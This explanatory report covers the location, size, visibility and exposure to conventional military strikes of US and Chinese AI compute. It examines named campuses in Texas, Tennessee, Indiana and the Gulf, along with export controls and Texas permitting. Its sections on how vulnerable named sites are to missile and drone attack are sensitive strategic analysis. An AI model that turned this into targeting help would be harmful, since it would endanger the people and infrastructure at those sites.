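# Where US and Chinese AI Compute Is Located, and How Detectable and Exposed It Is

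## What AI compute is, and what it means to locate, see and reach it

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips, called accelerators, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. These chips sit in AI data centers, which differ from the ordinary data centers that store email and serve web pages mainly in the equipment in their racks and how much electricity it needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI chips and sites, counts nearby buildings that run such chips as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km, and the buildings need not share a network. A large site with several buildings is usually called a campus.

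Strategists want to know where this compute is because chips have become a main object of US–China rivalry. In *The chip war's next battleground*, Miller expects AI supply chains to be the prime battleground between the two countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, argues that nobody can tell how well American export controls work without a credible count of China's compute. Strategists also want to know how exposed the compute is, because large data centers cannot be moved in a war and some theorists have proposed that rivals might deter one another by threatening these sites.

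### What the buildings contain

The accelerators are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), alongside Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and, in China, Huawei's Ascend. They sit in racks of servers, and cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one calculation. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment draws 1,472 watts per installed H100 when the supporting equipment is included. The estimate is based on disclosures by CoreWeave, a cloud company, which imply that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts (MW) during 2024.

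Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a site also needs pumps, coolant loops, fans and chillers to carry the heat outdoors. A substation steps down high-voltage power from the grid or an on-site plant to a voltage the buildings can use. Batteries and backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the supply fails.

Training explains part of the crowding. A training run splits one calculation among many chips, which have to combine their results after each step before the next can start. One slow link delays the whole run, so developers have a strong reason to put the chips close together on a fast network. Serving a finished model to users, called inference, is different because one user's request does not depend on another's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, with around a billion users, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly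 between inference and research and development. Most of the company's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Much of this work could presumably run at smaller, scattered sites. The technical need for one huge campus is therefore weaker than the size of the largest campuses suggests. Economics probably explains the rest, because a developer that has already secured land, a grid connection and a construction crew gains by filling the site.

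The sites are growing fast. The largest draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and since 2024 the record power for a single site has doubled about every ten months and the record computing capacity about every seven. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published how much power its total compute requires over time. That figure grew from roughly 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes.

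### Measuring a site

Chips differ so much in performance that a plain count of them means little, so analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's.

The H100e is a crude unit because it leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software, which, as ChinaTalk points out, also determine what a chip can do. This omission has become more serious as inference has grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for serving AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e figures for Huawei's chips need particular caution because the chips' rated speed may not match their performance in real use.

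IT power is the peak electrical power available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 1.3 MW from its supply for every megawatt its computers can use.

OpenAI Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, shows how the units convert. Epoch AI lists it at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. Overhead at sites in the database adds 20% to 50% to IT power (a PUE of 1.2 to 1.5), so the campus's facility power should be roughly 1.0 to 1.2 GW. At the database's average PUE of about 1.3, it would be about 1,070 MW. Data centers typically average 60–80% of their facility capacity, so actual consumption would be about 640 to 860 MW.

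Going from power to chips takes one more piece of knowledge, the model of chip. If Abilene held only H100s, at 1,472 watts each, 824 MW would support about 560,000 of them. The campus in fact holds Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI equated about 100,000 Blackwells there with 250,000 H100e in September 2025, and it allows 2,080 watts of IT power for the B200, a common Blackwell model. On those figures 1,019,000 H100e would mean around 408,000 chips drawing about 850 MW, close to the 824 MW in the database. (This is a check on consistency and no more, as all the inputs are Epoch's.)

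So power is an unreliable guide to compute unless the hardware and date are known. For March 2026, Epoch put the same campus at 590 MW and about 510,000 H100e, or only 864 per megawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most IT power of any known AI data center (1,037 MW), but at 818,000 H100e it has much less computing capacity than Abilene.

### Location, ownership, use and jurisdiction

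"American compute" and "Chinese compute" can each mean at least four things, depending on whether the term refers to where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or which state can make binding rules about them.

The chips at Abilene are in Texas, Oracle owns them, OpenAI uses them, and the United States has authority over the land and both companies. These distinctions matter little there, except that a list of owners would omit OpenAI. Such omissions are typical, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The user of a chip can also change without the chip moving. For example, SpaceXAI, the company behind the Colossus data centers in Memphis, has begun to rent capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

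The best-known developers do not account for most of the total either. The median estimates in Epoch AI's survey of users add up to about 6.1 million H100e for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, out of a world stock of around 20 million. This fits Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

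These distinctions matter when a data center and its owner are in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a firm is headquartered from where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in its map of the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. The report cautions that neither connection alone establishes government control. A state that hosts a data center can inspect it, tax it or order it to close, while the owner's home state can give orders to the company. A state whose firms design the chips may have leverage over both through export licences.

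ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* reports that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the compute that Chinese firms may rent. The United States is now regulating machines in other countries, partly because of who uses them remotely. The piece also suggests that if the cap does not apply inside the United States, Chinese firms could move their rented work from Johor, in Malaysia, to the suburbs of Washington. They could then be using chips in Virginia that are American by location, ownership and jurisdiction.

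### American and Chinese shares

The newest estimate of national shares is based on where chips are located, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, in an entry dated 27 October 2026, that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch built the estimate from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records are useful because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (joining processor and memory into one unit), so a chip bound for a data center elsewhere normally has to pass through customs, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. Production data is needed for chips that China both makes and installs, because they never cross a border.

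The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, uses the same estimate to put it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there has a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It counts chips that have arrived since 2022, including some that have failed or been retired and others that are still waiting for power. The more serious weakness is smuggling, because smugglers may declare the wrong goods or the wrong destination. Trade records can sometimes reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3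 billion of smuggled chips. Across all routes, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock.

Counting compute by owner rather than location gives China about half as large a share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, and adding the median estimate for smuggling raises it to about 8%, close to the location figure. The US location figure of 72% is similar to the five companies' share only by coincidence, since it covers all compute on US soil, whoever owns it, while their share covers what they own anywhere in the world.

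Neither count includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include it in an April 2026 estimate, which put the compute available to China, at home and remotely, at about 2.8 million H100e. Two authors independently reached nearly the same number, one by adding up the supply of chips and the other by working back from what China's AI models would need, but they claim confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The world stock is 20 million H100e or somewhat more, so 2.8 million is at most about 14% of it. A later study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a higher figure of 4.6 million H100e for 2026, including about 1 million from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

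These sources disagree about how much compute China rents from foreign clouds. The share is a little over a fifth of the total in the Institute for Progress study and two-fifths according to ChinaTalk. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, a large part of the compute China depends on is outside the country. The 10% share is the right figure for compute located in China, but it understates what Chinese developers can use.

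### Four levels of visibility

Trade records can show which country a chip is in, but not which building. Four levels of visibility describe what outsiders can know about a site, and a bakery can illustrate them.

*Detecting* a site means knowing that something is there. *Identifying* it means knowing that it is an AI data center and not a warehouse or an ordinary server hall. *Characterising* it means knowing how much compute it holds, whose it is and what it is for. *Monitoring* it means knowing whether it is running or changing.

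Analysts can succeed at one level and still fail at the next. Abilene is easy to detect and identify, and analysts have characterised it in some detail, but its capacity in megawatts does not show how heavily its chips are used on a given day. A site's purpose can be harder to learn than its size. Google's data centers are publicly known, but Epoch's estimate of the compute that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because outsiders do not know how the parent company divides its machines.

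*Coverage* is the share of all existing AI compute that a database has placed at known sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 44% of the world total, across 86 sites. Much of the rest may be at smaller sites that nobody has yet examined, rather than hidden. Coverage also differs between countries, so a tally of known sites is a poor way to estimate national shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on computing clusters, warns readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

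### What exposure means

A conventional strike is a physical attack with non-nuclear weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones. Exposure here means how likely such a strike is to reach a site and disable important compute. It has four parts.

*Reach* is whether an attacker's weapons can get to the site. *Defences* are whatever stops or diverts an attack on the way, and they may cope with one weapon but fail against several at once. *Fragility* is how much of the site stops working when part of it is damaged. *Concentration* is how much of the total compute sits in one place and could therefore be lost together.

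One low factor can keep a site's exposure low even when the others are high. A fragile building has little exposure if it is beyond the range of every likely attacker, as does a building within easy range that holds only a thousandth of its user's compute. Identifying the second case requires knowing who uses the chips, which a map of sites does not show. A strike on a rented hall outside the US and China would hit the host country's territory, destroy the property of a company that might be based in a second country, and interrupt the work of a developer in a third.

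## Where the largest US AI campuses are and why they were built there

The largest AI campuses in the United States are in the South and the Midwest, and the towns they are in are publicly known. The first five rows of the table give Epoch AI's estimates at the end of November 2026. The other rows cover some smaller and unfinished campuses, with older dates, and come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *Colossus 1*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Meta Hyperion*.

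| Campus | Town | Chip owner | Main user | IT power (MW) | H100e | Planned IT power (MW) | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 (2027) | Nov 2026 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 (2028) | Nov 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 | Nov 2026 |
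| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 (2028) | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta area, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 636 | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 369 | 446,000 | 2,263 (2028) | July 2026 |
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 | 276,000 | none given | June 2026 |
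| Madison Mega Site | Canton, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic (speculative) | 284 | 214,000 | 683 (2028) | July 2026 |
| Hyperion | Holly Ridge, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | under construction | none yet | 1,632 (2028) | Sept 2026 |

The ranking of the largest campuses is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is smaller than that. On 27 November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. It later raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, which may have been well after SpaceXAI switched the machines on. Google's Pryor (North) site in Oklahoma is also near the top by compute, with 637,000 H100e on less than 473 MW.

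Epoch projects a different ranking by 2028, with Fairwater Wisconsin first, followed by New Carlisle, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Hyperion. The projected compute is less certain than the projected power. Epoch expects 4.1 million H100e at Hyperion, about 2,500 per megawatt. That is twice Abilene's figure and depends on chips Meta has yet to install.

Past projected dates have also been too early. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Based on Epoch's later figures and its default allowances for overhead, New Carlisle reached 1 GW around March, Colossus 2 by June and Abilene in about November, while Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still below that level at the end of November.

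Epoch AI covers 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. The number of sites in a state is a poor guide to their size. Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa have none of the five largest campuses, while Tennessee, Indiana and Georgia have one each. In August 2024 the largest campus was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch estimated at 80,000 H100e, about a twentieth of Colossus 2 today. Most of the newest very large campuses are elsewhere, apparently because of electricity.

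### Why delay costs more than expensive electricity

Time to power is how long a developer must wait before a site has the electricity it needs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, argues that this wait matters more than any other cost it examined. The paper models the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data center over a twelve-year life in ten countries. In the model, a US site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The paper then changes one condition at a time.

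| Change to a 100 MW US site | Value lost over its life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment disappears | $61 million |
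| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

At full capacity, the site takes in nearly $200 million a month, while electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's baseline. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, and its price is similar everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little. A year's delay holds back as much as $2.4 billion of revenue. The actual loss is much smaller because most of that money still arrives later, but it is worth less by then, and the developer may be paying interest in the meantime.

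Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limits. It relies mainly on public data, though much of the industry's relevant information is secret, and a 100 MW site is small compared with the campuses in the table. The result also depends on strong demand. A 5% rise in the site's steady revenue raises its value by about 8.5%, which is more than the loss from a year's delay. If profits were small, electricity prices would matter more. The ranking also depends on which changes are compared, since a year's delay and a doubling of prices are not equally likely. Still, the model explains why a developer might pay a high price for power that is available now.

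### Grid queues and gas turbines

Most of the waiting is for the grid. Power plants that joined the US grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, compared with less than two years for those that joined between 2000 and 2007, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Buyers in North America now wait more than two years for large transformers, and sometimes five. The US built about 700 miles of long-distance transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

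A developer can shorten the wait for a grid connection by taking over a site that already has one, which helps explain why several AI sites are on old industrial land. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI and its partners chose a plant in Lordstown, Ohio, owned by the manufacturer Foxconn, that already had a substation.

The other way is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the utility's meter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it can get a site running a year or more sooner. It costs more per unit than grid power in most markets, so its popularity is some evidence for their view that developers will pay for speed. On-site generation also makes a nearby gas supply valuable. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s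 $24B Starbase*, found partial support for an initial hunch that wind and cheap gas made West Texas one of the best places in the country to build.

However, large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. Most operators therefore treat on-site gas as temporary power until they can connect to the grid. Few contractors have experience running a gigawatt-scale campus on turbines alone.

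### Land, water, taxes and fibre

The need for large plots rules out many places, although land is a small part of the cost. Hyperion's site is more than three times the size of Central Park. Microsoft has bought 1,900 acres around Mount Pleasant, including land where Wisconsin had once expected Foxconn to build factories, according to Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*. Plots of this size are hard to find in a city, and a developer who wants to add buildings later needs the space from the start.

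Water probably limits the largest campuses less than public debate suggests, because several use little of it for cooling. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment, and New Carlisle uses outside air. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that about a tenth of the cooling at Fairwater Wisconsin uses outside air and switches to water only on the hottest days. A community can still reject a project over its water use, especially in a dry state like Texas.

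Tax breaks are valuable, as the Carnegie figures show, but many states offer them, including Ohio, which has a sales-tax law for data centers. Ohio's largest campuses must also pay the utility AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the power demand they sign up for, whether or not they use it. Even so, Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) reports that Meta and Google both aim to reach 1 GW there by the end of 2026.

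Fibre-optic cable limits the choice of site less than power does, though Epoch AI finds that many new sites are close to both fibre networks and large power lines. Companies also use fibre to connect distant campuses. Fairwater Atlanta, for example, is part of Microsoft's AI WAN project (a WAN, or wide-area network, connects computers in different places). *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, spans Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and that most of its chips were doing inference at the time.

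Opposition from residents has become a separate obstacle. Lordstown has banned further data centers, and OpenAI's Michigan site has met local resistance. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline that appeared with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Building where officials can stop a project halfway risks the kind of delay that is very costly in the Carnegie model.

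### Abilene, Texas

The first site of Stargate, the $500 billion construction programme that OpenAI leads, is on the Lancium Clean Campus in Abilene. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that two closely linked companies, Crusoe and Lancium, took charge of the power supply.

The Abilene site already had a 200 MW substation when crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on 31 May 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces the substation to 2022. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply both buildings. The rest of the campus needed a second substation of 1 GW, which was still unfinished when the first building opened. In September 2025, satellite images showed five gas turbines beside Building 2 and another five under construction. The developers were using the three power sources at different stages so that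 no building had to wait for the slowest source.

Nvidia's racks began arriving in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully running by late September, 16 months after clearing began. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count 13 months because they measure only until the first phase received power. Building 2 followed in December 2025 and Buildings 3 and 4 in about May 2026. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW.

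Nobody has confirmed the last two buildings. Epoch dates their opening to 1 November by comparing photographs. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had in September, and Epoch assumes that Building 3 took seven more months to open. But elsewhere in the same timeline, Building 3 opens in late May, after eight months, which would move Building 8's opening to late November. The firm figures for Abilene are therefore 618 MW and about 764,000 H100e, and the other 206 MW in the table is an estimate.

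Abilene gave the project a tax abatement. Oracle's representatives have said that the city will still collect about $30 million a year and gain 1,000 long-term jobs, but Kern cites a Texas Tribune estimate that about 100 people can run the campus. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%. OpenAI has pulled out of a planned expansion at the site, despite its good access to power.

### Memphis and Southaven

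SpaceXAI, then called xAI, accepted even more expense and inconvenience to build quickly. In the summer of 2024 it took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis and installed 100,000 H100s there in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The site became Colossus 1, and in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of its capacity.

Colossus 2 also began beside an existing building. Crews started clearing land on 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the first group of about 110,000 Nvidia processors was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. That was half the time Abilene took to open its first building, and Colossus 2 had more than twice the power (239 MW against 103 MW). The site reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June.

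The company did this with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the Memphis buildings, and with a large battery facility beside the data center. A gas plant needs an air pollution permit, and Mississippi and Tennessee have different regulators. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have put the turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention about 460 MW of turbine generating capacity for Colossus, while Measured AI describes a 1.2 GW gas plant. The figures may refer to different dates or to different parts of the complex. Epoch AI calculated that the turbines in place by June 2026 could support about 900 MW of IT power, which is close to what a 1.2 GW plant would supply after cooling and other overhead. Measured AI says SpaceXAI built the complex "off the grid", but Epoch cites a notice from the Memphis utility about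 requests for grid power at Colossus 2. The turbines may therefore be a temporary source until grid power is available, as at other campuses.

Measured AI counts three data center buildings in the complex, which are now also split between the two states. One state can therefore regulate a building on the campus while its neighbour regulates the machines that power it.

### New Carlisle, Indiana

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has developed more slowly toward a similar size. Amazon began looking for a site in late 2022 and visited New Carlisle in spring 2023, according to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon’s Indiana AI Megaproject*. WhatJobs is a recruitment site, so these dates are tentative. Amazon chose 1,200 acres of farmland, where it plans 30 buildings that would eventually draw 2.2 GW.

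How long Amazon took to build its Indiana campus depends on the start date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the opening of those buildings to 23 June 2025, 16 months later. If the search for a site did begin in late 2022, the whole process took about two and a half years. The Carnegie estimate that a typical large American project needs 24 months to start running also leaves out the early search for land and permits.

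The campus then grew to 626 MW in December 2025, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October. The October figure is again an estimate. Epoch assumes that a building is running about five months after it gets a roof, and it allowed extra time for Buildings 17 and 18 because their cooling equipment was unfinished. The next 14 buildings are due in March 2028, but Epoch's evidence for that date is inconsistent. It recorded foundations for them in May 2026 in one entry, but bare land in June in another.

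Unlike Memphis, New Carlisle did not depend on on-site turbines. The local utility expects its peak demand to roughly double once the campus is complete, according to Particle News' *Amazon Switches On $11 Billion Indiana AI Campus for Anthropic*, and some residents worry about the environmental effects and the cost. Few utilities will take on a customer as large as all their others combined, and this one's willingness to do so may have been the town's main attraction. Amazon also saved time by using its own Trainium chips, which were easier for it to obtain than Nvidia's, and by hiring four general contractors.

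### The Texas pause

Texas has more known AI sites than any other state, partly because projects there have moved quickly, but the state government slowed them down in 2026. On 3 August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators must audit every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid before any could move forward. The same day, ERCOT, which runs that grid, suspended its first joint review of large connection requests. ERCOT expected the audit to cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. By November, the audit covered 465.

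The order did not ban construction. Existing data centers could keep operating, and projects outside ERCOT's grid followed other rules (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data center projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Developers facing a slow grid usually turn to on-site gas turbines, but the halt closed off that option because turbines need air permits.

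The environmental halt ended first. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. The first permit after that seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, in far south Texas.

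The audit was still under way on 3 December, so Abbott's August order kept the pause on grid approvals in place. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had responded by then. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December.

What happens next is uncertain because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised her own moratorium. She has since said she does not think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A majority of the state senate has signed on to a bill that would set rules on cooling, water, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027.

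The damage to the AI build-out is probably smaller than the number of paused projects suggests. Requests to join the Texas grid total 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and the chair of the utility commission has said that much of that load will never come. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* cites an estimate of about 3.4 GW of data centers operating in Texas, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. But the four-month delay from August to December is costly for a project that was otherwise ready to connect. On the Carnegie figures, a three-month delay would cost a 100 MW site about $178 million.

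### Protection from attack

No public evidence shows that fear of a military attack influenced where companies put these campuses. The recorded reasons, which are power, land, speed and permits, are enough to explain why so many sites are inland. Consistent with this, the Carnegie model includes tariffs, taxes and climate for a US site but adds war insurance and war delays only for the United Arab Emirates. Companies do not publish all their reasons for choosing a site, so security may have played a minor part.

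Some of the companies' choices suggest that protection was not a priority. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta houses computing equipment at Prometheus in weatherproof tents, rented halls and ordinary data center buildings. Tents save construction time but offer almost no resistance to a blast. Starbase is on the Gulf coast beside the Mexican border. That would be a poor site for a company that wanted distance from either, but SpaceX is based there.

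In 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. It publicly justified using this land by saying that it had energy infrastructure in place and could offer faster permits, which also drew developers to private sites. The fences and guards at a federal reservation should make it harder for intruders to reach the machines, but they offer little protection against missiles.

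Developers show some reluctance to disclose their exact locations. ERCOT asked more than 400 Texas projects for permission to publish their audit answers, including GPS coordinates, and by 3 December only six had indicated that they were open to it. An ERCOT executive told the commission that concern about exact locations was part of the reason, and ERCOT now plans to ask for the county instead. KEDT does not report whether the developers were worried about sabotage, protesters or competitors.

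## US and Chinese compute hosted in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

American and Chinese companies both put AI compute in third countries, but for different reasons. American companies can buy the best chips but often have to wait for electricity, which some Gulf governments offer to supply sooner and help pay for. Chinese companies go abroad mainly for chips. The United States has barred them from importing the most advanced ones since 2022, but they can rent the same hardware in countries that can still buy it, especially Malaysia.

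The US government may still have authority over a data center abroad if an American company runs it. Veld and Baker's *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* examines 775 data center projects outside the United States and initially estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The largest plan in the Gulf is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit in 2025. It was to cover 26 square kilometres and reach 5 GW. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

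Stargate UAE is the first phase of that campus, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse this phase with the whole campus. For example, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) puts the cost of all 5 GW at more than $30 billion, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt. Reuters is more likely to be right, because $30 billion for 5 GW is only $6 million per megawatt. On the Carnegie figures, a site built at that cost would bring in revenue equal to its whole construction cost in about three months, which is implausibly short.

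The first 200 MW was due to open by the end of 2026. When the contractor ALEC reported its 2025 results, it had put up the building structures and was well into the electrical and mechanical work, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. Officials later promised 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but the other accounts all give 200 MW. In late October, The National still described progress on the first phase as unclear, so there is no good public evidence that any of the 5 GW is running. The first 200 MW would be about a quarter of the size of Abilene.

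Neither Reuters nor The National reports who will own the chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. In return for access to Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

The chips also need American approval. The United States used to prohibit large exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, but in 2025 it allowed Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 each (Wilkins, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*). 35,000 B200s would use about 73 MW, based on Epoch AI's allowance of 2,080 watts per chip. That is less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, so the project probably depends on further approvals.

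In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Advanced chips bound for the UAE now need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The effect on Stargate UAE depends on which of its partners are on the list.

### Humain and Qatar

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW of computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain will presumably own these chips and rent them out, because it is the company dealing with Nvidia. A Saudi state fund would then own machines in Saudi Arabia that an American company uses under an American export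 licence.

Humain's planned 84 MW is small by American standards. It is hard to tell how much AI compute is already running in the Gulf. Epoch AI's overview of its database names only two foreign sites, both in Malaysia, which is weak evidence that the Gulf has no sites of similar size in operation.

On 23 November the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, more than eight times the earlier limit for either neighbour. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centers in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, a state-owned company. If all 300,000 were B200s, they would need about 620 MW of IT power. The approval only allows the chips to be shipped, and Qatar still needs buildings and electricity for them.

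### What the owners decided after the attacks

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops and that came under attack during the war.

By September the Emirati authorities were redesigning the campus. Four of the six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters said the project would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. The authorities were considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems.

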